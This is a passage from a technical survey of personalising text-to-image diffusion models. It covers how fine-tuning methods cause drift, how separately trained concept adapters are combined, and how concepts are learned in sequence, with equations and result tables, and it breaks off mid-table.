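BOFT, the method of *Parameter-Efficient Orthogonal Finetuning via Butterfly Factorization* (2023), instead multiplies the original matrix by an orthogonal one, which can rotate or reflect vectors but preserves their lengths and the angles between them:

$$W'=WR\qquad R=B_1B_2\cdots B_m$$

Each $B_i$ is a sparse orthogonal matrix, meaning that most of its entries are zero, which keeps the number of trained parameters low.

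Neither restriction limits the change to prompts containing the trigger word. For an input $x$, SVDiff changes the output by $\sum_i\delta_i(v_i\cdot x)u_i$, where $v_i$ and $u_i$ are the columns of $V$ and $U$. This is zero only if $x$ has no component along any direction whose strength has changed. BOFT changes the output by $W(Rx-x)$, which is generally zero only for inputs that $R$ leaves unchanged. An unrelated prompt is unlikely to meet either condition in every layer.

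The measurements agree. The table gives results from Laria and colleagues before and after adding drift correction.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Colour drift | Likeness (DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 75.92 → 80.98 | 0.56 → 0.30 | 0.424 → 0.428 |
| Custom Diffusion | 79.98 → 82.36 | 0.52 → 0.30 | 0.442 → 0.438 |
| SVDiff | 77.40 → 80.60 | 0.87 → 0.30 | 0.502 → 0.429 |
| BOFT | 76.60 → 78.72 | 0.57 → 0.34 | 0.377 → 0.404 |

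The CIFAR-10 figures for SVDiff and BOFT are based on the assumption that the paper printed their scores under the wrong test-set names. The printed scores would mean that SVDiff doubled the model's accuracy on aircraft and halved it on flowers, but they make sense if the test sets are in the same order as in the paper's main results. With that order, both methods lost about as much accuracy as DreamBooth with an adapter. SVDiff also had the largest colour drift, and correcting it reduced likeness considerably.

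More favourable reports on SVDiff come from different kinds of test. *SVDiff* reports less language drift than full fine-tuning when the model learns a single picture and then edits it, for instance by changing a dog's pose. *Source-Prior-Driven Selective Adaptation for Efficient Diffusion Model Finetuning* (2026) finds that SVDiff preserves the base model's abilities well, and notes that the method can train only about 200,000 parameters on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

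A method can also preserve a model's existing knowledge by teaching it little about the new concept. In *Preserve and Personalize*, Kim and colleagues found that SVDiff had the best prompt fidelity of the fine-tuning methods they compared (0.319) but by far the worst likeness (a DINO score of 0.384). But in the table above, SVDiff has the best likeness and the most colour drift. How much a method preserves therefore depends heavily on how far training has gone, and a fair comparison would need models with equal likeness.

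Kim and colleagues limit the distance that the weights can move, and they give a theoretical reason for doing so. If the noise prediction changes at a bounded rate as the weights move, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\Vert\,p_{\theta_0})\le C\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert$$

where $p_\theta$ and $p_{\theta_0}$ are the distributions of pictures from the fine-tuned and base models, and $C$ is a constant. When they penalised movement more strongly, the model's predictions for an empty prompt did change less. But the bound covers the distribution as a whole. A rare flower makes up so little of that distribution that the model could forget it almost entirely without changing the total much.

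### Why average quality scores miss the damage

The usual scores for image quality, FID and KID, have the same weakness because each gives one number for a whole set of pictures. FID summarises each set by the mean and covariance of its features, as computed by an image network, and measures the distance between the two summaries. KID compares the features of the two sets in another way.

Suppose a set of images covers 100 equally common subjects, and fine-tuning shifts the average features of one subject by a distance $d$. The average of the whole set moves by only $d/100$. FID squares this distance, so the shift adds $d^2/10{,}000$, whereas comparing that subject alone would give $d^2$. The covariance part of FID also dilutes the change.

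Laria and colleagues avoided this by calculating the scores separately for each prompt. KID then rose from 0.01 in the control with different seeds to 1.41 for DreamBooth. FID was less informative. With drift correction it was 29.1, slightly better than the control's 31.3, even though the colours had still shifted nearly three times as much.

A follow-up from the same research group, Laria, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DriftScope*, looks for damage that FID and KID miss when they cover many prompts at once. It first uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an image's features into a large number of separate signals, many of which correspond to a recognisable visual concept. If $a_k$ is the average strength of signal $k$ in the base model's pictures and $a'_k$ its average in the fine-tuned model's, the drift score is

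$$\omega(k)=\sigma(a'_k-a_k)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. A score of 0.5 means no change, a score near 1 means that the concept has become more prominent, and a score near 0 means that it has faded. Over 10,000 prompts, changing only the random seed kept the scores close to 0.5. After fine-tuning on a dog, many scores lay near 0 or 1. BOFT and SVDiff showed this pattern too, though the paper gives only plots for them.

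A shift in these signals does not prove that the model has lost an ability, so Laria, Han and colleagues also ran a classification test. They based it on a method from *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which compares real photographs with 240 reference pictures of each class generated by the model. This method takes 0.03 seconds per photograph on a test with 1,000 classes, against about 1,000 seconds for the noise-prediction method. Qi and colleagues model how the reference pictures vary within each class, whereas *DriftScope* averages the pictures' CLIP vectors for each class and assigns a photograph to the class with the nearest average.

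The paper's main result is that a class can lose up to 18.9 points of accuracy while FID and KID stay low. That figure comes from using SPM, a concept-removal method, to remove nudity from a model. It shows that FID and KID can miss damage to a class, but it doesn't measure how much damage a trigger word does.

For DreamBooth, the paper reports the average change in accuracy over models fine-tuned on ten concepts, with the standard deviation, but does not report worst-class drops.

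| Base model | CIFAR-10 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | +0.96 ± 7.95 | −2.88 ± 12.21 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | −2.22 ± 5.73 | −0.74 ± 10.91 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | +0.84 ± 8.88 | −0.21 ± 10.72 |

The standard deviation of 12.21 points is between the ten fine-tuned models, and it shows that the change in overall accuracy varied widely with the concept each model had learned. It doesn't support the inference by Laria, Han and colleagues that most flower classes are unaffected and some are severely damaged, because a model that lost 15 points could have lost them evenly across all the flowers. The average changes are also too close to zero, given the spread, to show that DreamBooth lowers accuracy. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 on flowers, the standard error of the average is $12.21/\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.9 points, which is larger than the drop.

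This differs from the earlier finding on the same base model, where CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by 5.7 points. The choice of classifier may explain part of the gap. Classification by noise prediction depends on small differences in error between prompts, whereas an average of 240 pictures can stay close to "frog" even if some of the frogs come out badly. DreamBooth may therefore weaken the model's fine distinctions between classes more than its ability to draw recognisable examples.

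### Searching for the words that changed most

Classification tests cover only the classes somebody has chosen. The DriftScope tool searches for affected words instead. It starts from a template such as "A photo of a [MASK]" and uses a language model that fills in blanks to propose a word. The base and fine-tuned models then process the prompt from the same starting noise, and the tool measures the difference between their attention maps:

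$$D(p)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert A^{(\ell)}_{\text{base}}(p,z_s)-A^{(\ell)}_{\text{tuned}}(p,z_s)\big\rVert_1$$

Here $A^{(\ell)}$ is the attention map in layer $\ell$, and $z_1,\dots,z_S$ are different starting noises. The tool adjusts learned vectors in front of the template so that the language model proposes words with a larger $D$. Laria, Han and colleagues ran this search 500 times for each fine-tuned model and kept the five words that came up most often. They also reversed the goal to find the words that had changed least.

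Fine-tuning on a dog changed the words "bible", "dragon", "car", "report" and "devil" the most in Stable Diffusion 3.5. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the most-changed words included "dog" itself, "woman" and "car". To check the lists, the researchers generated 100 pictures per word with each model and used CLIP to measure how similar the base and fine-tuned models' pictures were.

| Fine-tuned model | Most-changed words | Least-changed words |
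|---|---|---|
| SPM (concept removal) | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The search works fairly well for concept removal, less well for DreamBooth on the older models, and not at all by this measure on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The word lists for that model also suggest that the search fails, because after training on a waterfall, "girl", "vampire" and "woman" appear among both the most-changed and the least-changed words. One possible reason is that attention maps show where a word acts but not what it contributes there, so a change in the values affects them only indirectly.

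Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures scored higher than 2.1's for quality and prompt match, both for the most-changed words (0.69 against 0.39) and for the least-changed words (0.71 against 0.42). Laria, Han and colleagues also suggest, based on the most-changed words, that 3.5 resists damage better. But the gap is almost the same for both groups of words, so it probably reflects how good the two base models were to begin with.

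## When several trigger words are used together

Suppose a user trains one adapter on photographs of a cat and another on photographs of a toy, then loads both for the prompt "a V1 cat beside a V2 toy", where V1 and V2 are the trigger words. The picture can go wrong in two ways. One subject may lose its learned appearance, so that the toy is an ordinary toy without the learned shape and colours. Or features of one subject may appear on the other, such as the cat's markings on the toy, a failure known as concept bleeding. Peng and colleagues show both failures with ordinary LoRA adapters and call the first identity missing and the second feature leakage.

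### Mistakes the base model already makes

Image models also mix up subjects without any fine-tuning. Kumari and colleagues' fine-tuned model could not produce a convincing picture of a learned cat and a learned dog together, or of a teddy bear and a plush tortoise. The original Stable Diffusion handled similar prompts for ordinary animals and toys poorly. In both models, the attention maps for "cat" and "dog" largely overlapped, so the two words were acting on the same parts of the image.

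Two comparisons help to find the cause. The first gives the base model the prompt "a cat beside a toy". If the markings spread there too, the adapters are not the only problem. The second loads both adapters but asks only for "a V1 cat". This prompt has no second subject, so if the likeness is worse than with the cat's adapter alone, the toy's adapter must be interfering.

### Why separately trained adapters collide

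With two adapters loaded, a layer computes $(W+\Delta W_1+\Delta W_2)x$ for each token vector $x$. Adapter 2 was not trained on the cat, and nothing in its training made $\Delta W_2x$ zero for the cat's prompts. Po, Yang and colleagues call this unwanted term crosstalk in *Orthogonal Adaptation for Modular Customization of Diffusion Models* (2023).

The linear layer from earlier sections gives a rough estimate of how much one adapter affects a prompt meant for another. Let each prompt be the sum of perpendicular unit vectors for the start token, the trigger and the class noun. "V1 cat" and "V2 toy" then share only the start token, so "V1 cat" receives 1/3 of the change that adapter 2 learned for the toy. If both subjects are cats, the prompts also share the noun and the fraction rises to 2/3. It is also 2/3 for a cat and a toy if both adapters use "sks" as the trigger, which can easily happen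 with downloaded adapters.

Real adapters may overlap more than this on the start token, where Peng and colleagues found that adapters have most of their effect. Adapters for similar subjects also resemble each other. In *LILAC*, Lupaşcu, Ripa and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap between adapters for different people averaged 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1, about five times the 0.020 for random adapters of the same size.

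In *Mix-of-Show*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2023) identify another cause. They trained trigger embeddings together with LoRA adapters, then generated pictures from the embeddings alone. Different characters looked much alike, because the adapters held most of what distinguished them. In a merged model, these similar embeddings must produce different characters, but they give the model little information about which one to draw.

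Concept bleeding also depends on which parts of the image each trigger word affects. Peng and colleagues found that a rare token's attention spreads over the whole image, especially the background, while the class noun's attention stays on the object. When a prompt contains two rare tokens, each one's attention therefore overlaps the other's subject. In their example of a dog wearing glasses, the dog took on the background colour from the photographs of the glasses.

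### Merging the weights

The simplest way to combine adapters is to average them, giving each of $n$ adapters weight $1/n$. This weakens crosstalk but weakens each identity just as much. In the linear layer with two adapters, "V1 cat" would receive half of the cat's change and a sixth of the toy's, the same ratio as before.

Kumari and colleagues avoid merging if they have all the photographs, by training on both subjects at once with a different rare token for each. For subjects trained separately, they solve for new key and value matrices:

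$$\hat W=\arg\min_W\lVert WC_{\text{reg}}^{T}-W_0C_{\text{reg}}^{T}\rVert_F\quad\text{subject to}\quad WC^{T}=V$$

Here $C$ contains the text vectors of the words in the subjects' captions, and $V$ contains the outputs that the separately trained matrices give for those words. The merged matrix has to reproduce these outputs exactly while changing the outputs for about 1,000 random captions, $C_{\text{reg}}$, as little as possible. The solution takes about two seconds to compute.

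Kumari and colleagues compared joint training and the merge with DreamBooth trained on both subjects. On five pairs of subjects, joint training scored 0.706 for likeness, while the merge and DreamBooth both scored 0.695. Both of their methods matched the prompt slightly better than DreamBooth (0.801 and 0.800, against 0.783). In a larger test with 101 combinations, likeness was 0.668 for joint training, 0.662 for DreamBooth and 0.658 for the merge. The merge is therefore a fast substitute for joint training, with a small loss of likeness. They also show examples with three learned concepts, but say that combining three or more is difficult.

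Gu and colleagues change both the adapters and the merging. To put more of the identity into the text, each concept has two learned words, one starting from random values and one from the class noun, with separate embeddings for different layers of the image network. Their merging step, gradient fusion, then looks for weights that behave like each adapter on that adapter's own inputs:

$$W=\arg\min_W\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert(W_0+\Delta W_i)X_i-WX_i\rVert_F^2$$

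$X_i$ is the set of inputs that reach the layer when the model draws concept $i$. The method records them while generating pictures with each adapter, so it doesn't need the original photographs. Unlike the constrained merge, this formula has no term for unrelated captions.

For real people, averaging ordinary adapters reduced likeness from 0.761 to 0.555, not far above the base model's 0.471 when prompted with only the class noun. With the richer embeddings, averaging reduced likeness from 0.802 to 0.634, while gradient fusion reduced it only to 0.770. The loss was smaller for objects, where averaging ordinary adapters reduced likeness from 0.864 to 0.778. This fits the idea that similar subjects interfere most.

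Even when the merged weights preserve each identity, the model can put it on the wrong subject. In one example, the identities of three people mixed and a red dress appeared on the wrong person. Gu and colleagues therefore ask the user for a layout, with a separate prompt for each region. The model computes cross-attention for each region from that region's prompt and substitutes the result for the general prompt's output there.

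### Keeping the adapters orthogonal

Gradient fusion takes about 15 minutes for each new combination. Po and colleagues instead prepare adapters during training so that users can simply add them together. In the notation $\Delta W_i=B_iA_i$, the matrix $A_i$ reads the input and $B_i$ writes the output. Their method fixes $A_i$ before training and trains only $B_i$, choosing the fixed matrices so that

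$$A_iA_j^{T}\approx 0$$

Without coordinating with each other, users draw random directions for their adapters from one shared set of perpendicular vectors. Each adapter uses only a few of the many directions available, so two adapters rarely share one.

The method is meant to work because adapter 2 responds to only a small part of any input, leaving most of what matters to concept 1 unchanged. However, adapter 2 also uses that small part to identify its own subject. A vector that appears in both prompts, such as the start token's, still triggers both adapters in full, even if their matrices are perpendicular.

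Po and colleagues reported good results on a version of Stable Diffusion suited to faces. Lupaşcu and colleagues quote the scores, which measure how often a face-recognition network accepted the person.

| Method | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary LoRA, averaged | 0.683 | 0.098 |
| Mix-of-Show, averaged | 0.728 | 0.706 |
| Mix-of-Show, gradient fusion | 0.728 | 0.717 |
| orthogonal adaptation | 0.740 | 0.745 |

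Gradient fusion has almost no advantage over averaging here, although it made a large difference in the tests by Gu and colleagues. The benefit may depend on how many concepts are merged and how similar they are.

Orthogonal adaptation did much worse when Lupaşcu and colleagues tried it on Qwen-Image-Edit, a newer model. The recognition rate fell from 0.929 for single people to 0.000 for groups of three. The zero exaggerates the failure, because the average similarity was 0.29 and a face counts as recognised only above 0.32. After further tuning, the rate averaged over random seeds was between 0.28 and 0.38, compared with 0.36 to 0.46 for ordinary adapters at the ranks tested with both methods. Changing the strength of the merged adapters hardly helped with pairs of people, except at double strength, which helped but reduced image fidelity.

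This may be weaker evidence against orthogonality than it seems, because the test may not have used the original method. Lupaşcu and colleagues describe freezing the matrix that produces the output, whereas Po and colleagues freeze the one applied to the input. Peng and colleagues also froze the input matrix. On SDXL, loading a second adapter then lowered the DINO score for a single subject by only 0.033, compared with 0.179 for ordinary adapters. Their adapters also scored lower before merging (0.495 against 0.535), so some of the protection may come from their having learned less.

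### Limiting each adapter to its own trigger

TARA, the method of Peng and colleagues, leaves the adapters separate and restricts where each one acts. If $X$ contains the prompt's token vectors as columns, the mask $M_i$ has ones in the column of trigger $i$ and zeros everywhere else. The keys and values in cross-attention come from

$$WX+\sum_i M_i\odot(\Delta W_iX)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. In "a V1 cat beside a V2 toy", the first adapter changes the key and value of V1 and the second those of V2. Neither changes "cat", "toy" or the start token. The mask is also active during training, which forces the adapter to store the subject at its trigger.

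The mask can't stop V1 from acting on the toy's part of the picture. In one example it restored the identities of a cat and a bowl, but the bowl still affected the cat's colour. Peng and colleagues therefore add a loss that pulls the trigger's key towards the key of the class noun:

$$L_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\left\lVert W_K^{(l)}x_{\text{class}}-\big(W_K^{(l)}+\Delta W_K^{(l)}\big)x_{\text{trigger}}\right\rVert_1$$

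The sum covers the $N$ cross-attention layers, and $L_{\text{align}}$ is added to the usual loss. V1 should then act where "cat" does. Key locking has a similar aim but fixes the trigger's key, while this loss only encourages a match.

Peng and colleagues trained adapters for the 30 standard DreamBooth subjects. They tested pictures of single subjects before and after loading a second adapter, then pictures of two to four subjects together. These are the DINO scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

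| Method | One subject | The same, second adapter loaded | Two subjects | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary LoRA | 0.440 | 0.333 | 0.294 | 0.284 | 0.253 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.433 | 0.111 | 0.136 | 0.153 | 0.175 |
| Mix-of-Show | 0.467 | 0.458 | 0.401 | 0.347 | 0.308 |
| orthogonal adaptation | 0.395 | 0.380 | 0.378 | 0.347 | 0.302 |
| TARA | 0.489 | 0.485 | 0.431 | 0.386 | 0.335 |

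TARA's tiny loss in the second column is to be expected, because if the prompt doesn't contain V2, the second mask is all zeros and that adapter adds nothing to the keys or values. The pictures with several subjects are a better test, and TARA scores highest in each case. The Custom Diffusion scores are hard to reconcile with the results of Kumari and colleagues. Its match with the prompt also collapsed after merging, so the merge may have failed in this setup.

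The mask provides most of the improvement. Averaged over two to four subjects, the mask alone raised the DINO score from 0.277 to 0.374, and adding the alignment loss raised it to 0.384. Prompt fidelity was slightly lower than with ordinary adapters (0.284 against 0.295), but this comparison makes ordinary adapters look better than they are. Their prompt fidelity for a single subject rose when a second adapter was loaded, because the picture becomes more like the base model's output as the learned identity fades.

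TARA's score also falls steadily as subjects are added. Part of the drop comes from the measurement, because a picture of a cat, a toy, a vase and a candle can't look much like photographs of the cat alone. A score for the whole picture also can't distinguish a correct cat beside a correct toy from two objects that each look partly like both. The test therefore shows better overall likeness, but not how often features still bleed between subjects.

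### Training only the values

*ConceptSplit* (2025) also limits each adapter to chosen tokens, but it changes only their values and leaves all keys unchanged, as TokenStream does for video.

The case for leaving the keys alone rests on how attention develops while a picture forms. The attention map of a word such as "dog" starts out scattered and gradually concentrates on the dog. *ConceptSplit* measures this with the entropy of the map:

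$$H=-\sum_{m,n}\hat A_{mn}\log\hat A_{mn}$$

Here $\hat A$ is the attention map over a 24 × 24 grid, scaled to sum to one. A lower $H$ means more concentrated attention. The table shows the average change per generation step for the prompt "A photo of a dog sitting next to a cat".

| What training changed | "dog" | "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (base model) | −0.0036 | −0.0045 |
| values | −0.0030 | −0.0051 |
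| keys | −0.0003 | −0.0003 |
| keys and values | −0.0004 | −0.0002 |
| the embedding (Textual Inversion) | −0.0009 | −0.0010 |

Attention concentrated about as quickly with new values as in the base model, but barely concentrated with new keys. This evidence covers only one prompt, and entropy doesn't measure whether the attention ended up on the right animal. Keys trained with a constraint such as TARA's might still work, but *ConceptSplit* did not test them.

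Because the base model's own maps for "dog" and "cat" can overlap, *ConceptSplit* also intervenes during generation. In the first 10 of 50 steps, it adjusts the noisy latent to push the maps of the learned words apart. It measures how different each pair of maps is with the KL divergence, combines the results into a harmonic mean $D$, and takes a gradient step to reduce

$$L=\max(0,\tau-D)$$

The harmonic mean is sensitive to the smallest value, so one badly overlapping pair is enough to keep the loss high. Once $D$ reaches the threshold $\tau$, the adjustment stops.

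The maps soon begin to merge again if the adjustment stops, but continuing it damages image quality. For the remaining steps, the method therefore marks the strongest 10% of each word's map as that word's region. It raises the word's attention there and blocks it in the other words' regions. The user doesn't have to supply a layout, because the regions come from the image as it forms.

*ConceptSplit* tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with ten prompts and 500 pictures for each combination. An object detector checked whether each picture contained every requested object. The table gives the percentage that did, with and without a learned background as an extra concept.

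| Method | Two objects | Two and background | Three objects | Three and background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 62.4 | 20.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.5 | 13.5 | 2.7 | 12.0 |
| Mix-of-Show's adapters | 34.2 | 23.7 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| keys and values, no intervention | 48.0 | 52.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| values only, no intervention | 55.0 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| values only, with intervention | 90.2 | 64.8 | 34.4 | 38.4 |

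Training only the values is not enough. It gave cleaner attention maps, but for two objects on a learned background it did far worse than training keys and values together. Most of the success comes from the intervention, and even with it, more than 60% of the pictures with three objects failed.

The detector checks for a dog, not for the particular dog, so likeness needs a separate score. For two objects without a background, the full method had a DINO score of 0.759, and the best competing method 0.566. (A second table lists 0.809 for the full method, but this is identical to its score for one object and looks like a copying error.)

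### Using one adapter at a time

A different approach is never to have two adapters active at once. A method called LoRA-Switch changes to the next adapter every few steps while a single picture forms. In Tsoumplekas, Bounareli and Argyriou (2026), in *Training-Free Multi-Concept LoRA Composition with Prompt-Aware Weighting*, the trigger words determine how many steps each adapter gets. The method removes adapter $i$'s trigger words from the prompt and measures how far the encoded prompt moves:

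$$m_i=1-\cos(c,c_{-i})\qquad w_i=\frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}$$

Here $c$ is the encoded prompt and $c_{-i}$ is the same prompt without those words. If the weights for two adapters are 0.6 and 0.4, a ten-step cycle uses the first adapter for six steps and the second for four. If one of the adapters is for a person, it is used for the last five steps of the whole process, because facial details form late.

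Tsoumplekas and colleagues combined two to five adapters on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. To avoid the problem with whole-picture scores, they cut each concept out of the generated picture and compared it with its most similar reference photograph. The weighted method averaged 53.06 for facial likeness, compared with 51.24 for plain switching and 55.07 for the person's adapter alone. The two switching methods had almost the same DINO scores (50.74 and 50.71). But when 16 people chose the best of five pictures, they picked the weighted method 47% of the time and plain switching 14%.

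The adapters were for characters, clothing, objects, backgrounds and styles, and the method assumes one character per picture. That is easier than drawing two cats, because their adapters would alternately change the same kind of animal.

Lupaşcu and colleagues keep the adapters separate. They first generate a scene with placeholder figures, then replace the figures one by one in an image-editing model, loading only the current subject's adapter. For three people on Qwen-Image-Edit, this gave a recognition rate of 0.861, compared with 0.961 for single people. With the adapters from the tuned merging test, and without excluding poorly learned people, the rate was 0.50, against 0.36 for merging. Separating the adapters therefore helps, but the 0.861 rate also depends on selecting people whom the model had learned well.

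Each replacement re-encodes the whole picture, which can gradually alter the people already in it. A model that keeps every subject on its own transparent layer avoided this, with recognition rates of 0.879 for one person and 0.877 for groups. Close contact is still a problem because later passes can't change an earlier subject, for example to fit two people's arms around each other. The test scenes were wide and mostly placed people side by side, so they rarely included such contact.

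### What each method requires

| Method | Before generation | During generation | Concepts in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| joint training | all photographs, and new training for each combination | nothing extra | 2, with examples of 3 |
| constrained merge | trained key and value matrices, about 2 seconds per merge | nothing extra | 2 |
| Mix-of-Show | special adapters, about 15 minutes per merge | a layout, to keep subjects apart | 2 to 4 |
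| orthogonal adaptation | special adapters, under a second per merge | nothing extra for the merged weights | 2 to 4 |
| TARA | adapters trained with the mask | the mask | 2 to 4 |
| *ConceptSplit* | value-only adapters, about 3 minutes each | latent adjustment and attention masks | 2 or 3 objects, plus a background |
| weighted switching | ordinary adapters and their trigger words | a schedule for the adapters | 2 to 5 |
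| one subject per pass | ordinary adapters for a suitable editing or layered model | one full pass per subject, sometimes plus one for the scene | 2 to 4 |

The last method is the slowest to use. Each pass took about 33 seconds on an H200, a data-centre graphics card, so a picture with two subjects took 99 seconds and one with four took 165. For many pictures of the same group, a single 15-minute merge would soon save time.

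People who download adapters from public collections have fewer options because most of these methods depend on how the adapter was trained. Adding TARA's mask to an adapter trained without it would probably weaken the subject, since the mask would remove the adapter's contribution at the start token, which accounts for much of its effect. Weighted switching is the easiest method to apply to downloaded adapters if their trigger words are known.

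The choice also depends on the base model, because TARA and *ConceptSplit* rely on cross-attention. In a joint-attention model such as FLUX, a change at V1 in one block can reach "toy" in the next, so a mask on the adapter's output would no longer confine the cat's features to the cat's trigger.

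## When concepts are added one after another

In continual personalisation, one model learns several trigger words in turn, such as one for a cat in January, one for a toy robot in February and one for a friend's face in March. The model has no access to the photographs of earlier subjects, which the user may have deleted or may not want to store, but it still has to draw every subject on request.

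When concepts are added one after another, each round of training starts from weights already trained on the earlier subjects. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) notes that repeated fine-tuning can overwrite parameters that older concepts depend on, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Separately trained adapters, by contrast, all start from the same base model, so they can interfere only when the user combines them.

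Someone who wants only one subject per picture can avoid the problem by loading one adapter at a time. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2023) reject this solution in *Continual Diffusion* because they also want pictures that combine subjects, such as a grandparent with a new pet. Merging did not solve the problem in their tests either. With Custom Diffusion's merge, the first person stayed recognisable through six concepts, but interference began after seven.

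### What plain fine-tuning loses

Smith and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on ten celebrities, one after another, using at least 15 photographs of each. They then prompted the final model for the first, sixth and tenth person. With DreamBooth, the triggers for the first and sixth produced almost the same face as the trigger for the tenth. With Custom Diffusion, the trigger for the sixth person produced the tenth person instead.

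The linear layer from earlier sections behaves similarly. Suppose each caption consists of the start token, a trigger and "person", and training on each caption continues until the layer's output is exactly right. The ten captions share two of their three vectors, and each round changes what those two contribute. After the tenth round, the first person's prompt produces about 1/3 of that person's features, 2/3 of the tenth person's, 2/9 of the ninth's and smaller shares of the others. That first third remains only because no later caption contains the first trigger.

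### How researchers score forgetting

Let $X_j$ be the real photographs of concept $j$ and $G_j^{(i)}$ the pictures that the model generates for it after round $i$. Smith and colleagues use two scores:

$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{MMD}\big(X_j,G_j^{(N)}\big)\qquad F=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\text{MMD}\big(G_j^{(j)},G_j^{(N)}\big)$$

MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance between two sets of pictures, computed here from their CLIP vectors. $A$ measures how far the final pictures are from the real person, and $F$ measures how much they have changed since the model learned that person. Lower is better for both. The table gives the results for the ten celebrities, with $A$ and $F$ multiplied by 1,000.

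| Method | $A$ | $F$ | CLIP likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 2.98 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| DreamBooth | 9.01 | 8.25 | 0.54 |
| Custom Diffusion, one concept after another | 7.72 | 7.08 | 0.63 |
| ordinary adapters, one after another | 5.57 | 3.96 | 0.69 |
| C-LoRA | 2.04 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

Textual Inversion causes no forgetting because it leaves the network unchanged, but it never captured the faces well. Even so, after ten people had been added, its $A$ was better than that of all three plain fine-tuning methods.

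### C-LoRA: protecting weights that earlier concepts changed

C-LoRA, the method of Smith and colleagues, adds a new low-rank change $\Delta W_t$ to the key and value matrices for each concept $t$. A penalty discourages it from changing the same weights as earlier concepts:

$$L=L_{\text{diff}}+\lambda\,\Big\lVert\,\Big|\sum_{i<t}\Delta W_i\Big|\odot\Delta W_t\Big\rVert_F^2$$

$L_{\text{diff}}$ is the usual training loss, and $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. If earlier concepts have moved one weight by 0.2 and another by 0.01, the penalty for changing the first is 400 times the penalty for changing the second by the same amount. The penalty uses the sum of the earlier changes, so if one concept raised a weight by 0.1 and another lowered it by 0.1, the sum is zero and the weight has no protection.

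C-LoRA's trigger words are new vocabulary entries with random initial embeddings, and its captions omit the class noun. In the linear layer, the prompts then share only the start token, so the first person's prompt keeps half of that person's features instead of a third. Ruiz and colleagues got very poor likeness without a noun, but they used an existing rare token. C-LoRA also trains the trigger's embedding, so the embedding can learn to represent a person.

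The penalty matters much more than the choice of trigger. Removing the penalty raised $A$ from 2.04 to 5.12. Adding "person" to the captions raised it only to 2.41 (standard deviation 0.42). Starting from existing tokens instead of random embeddings lowered $A$ slightly, to 1.95, but made pictures of two people together less reliable.

C-LoRA also did best on ten waterfalls, with an $A$ of 2.82 compared with 3.84 for Textual Inversion. But in a sequence of 50 faces and landmarks it eventually fell behind Textual Inversion, probably because all the earlier concepts restrict each new one.

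### CIDM: storing the adapters and weighting them by the prompt

*How to Continually Adapt Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Flexible Customization?* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIDM, a method that avoids overwriting earlier concepts by keeping a separate adapter for each task. It also learns separate trigger embeddings for each layer. During training, one penalty discourages a new adapter from using the same directions as earlier ones, and another term captures what related concepts have in common.

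When the user enters a prompt, CIDM compares it with the stored triggers and merges the adapters accordingly. If $m_i$ is the similarity between the prompt and concept $i$, that concept's adapter receives the weight

$$w_i=\frac{m_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_j m_j^4}}$$

With similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, the weights are 0.99 and 0.11, so the more relevant adapter dominates but the other still has some effect. Each stored adapter, including its triggers, is 0.25% of the size of the base model.

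Dong and colleagues tested ten tasks, seven with objects or animals (including two dogs and two cats) and three with styles. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, CLIP likeness was 73.7 for plain fine-tuning, 76.9 for C-LoRA and 78.0 for CIDM. On SDXL, the scores were 71.5, 77.8 and 79.5. CIDM also matched the prompts best on average. In a separate test, the merging step alone raised likeness from 74.6 to 77.3, and the full method reached 77.9, so most of the improvement came from merging. CIDM is therefore closer to adapter merging than to training a single set of weights.

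### Concept Neuron Selection: changing fewer weights

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models*, return to a single model without stored adapters. Their method, Concept Neuron Selection, limits which weights each concept can change. They use "neuron" to mean one entry in a key or value matrix, and they score each entry by

$$s_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\lVert c_i\rVert$$

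where $c_i$ contains the $i$-th feature of the caption's text vectors. An entry scores highly if it is large and acts on a feature that is strong in the caption. The selection has three steps:

1. Caption each photograph with a captioning model, and select the highest-scoring 30% of entries in each row of the matrices.
2. Keep only the entries selected for every photograph of the concept.
3. Remove those that a set of varied, unrelated prompts also selects every time.

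This leaves about 5% of the weights in these matrices, or 0.13% of the model's parameters. If an earlier concept used some of the same weights, a penalty keeps those weights close to both their original values and their values after training on the previous concept. The method also uses DreamBooth's prior preservation loss.

The selection of neurons depends on the captions, not directly on the pictures. Two brown terriers with similar captions would get nearly the same neurons, so the penalty would have to keep training on the second dog from disturbing what the model learned about the first.

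Liao and colleagues tested three sets of seven concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives CLIP scores for prompts with one learned concept and for prompts with several.

| Method | One: likeness | One: prompt | Several: likeness | Several: prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-LoRA | 71.82 | 66.12 | 66.15 | 60.30 |
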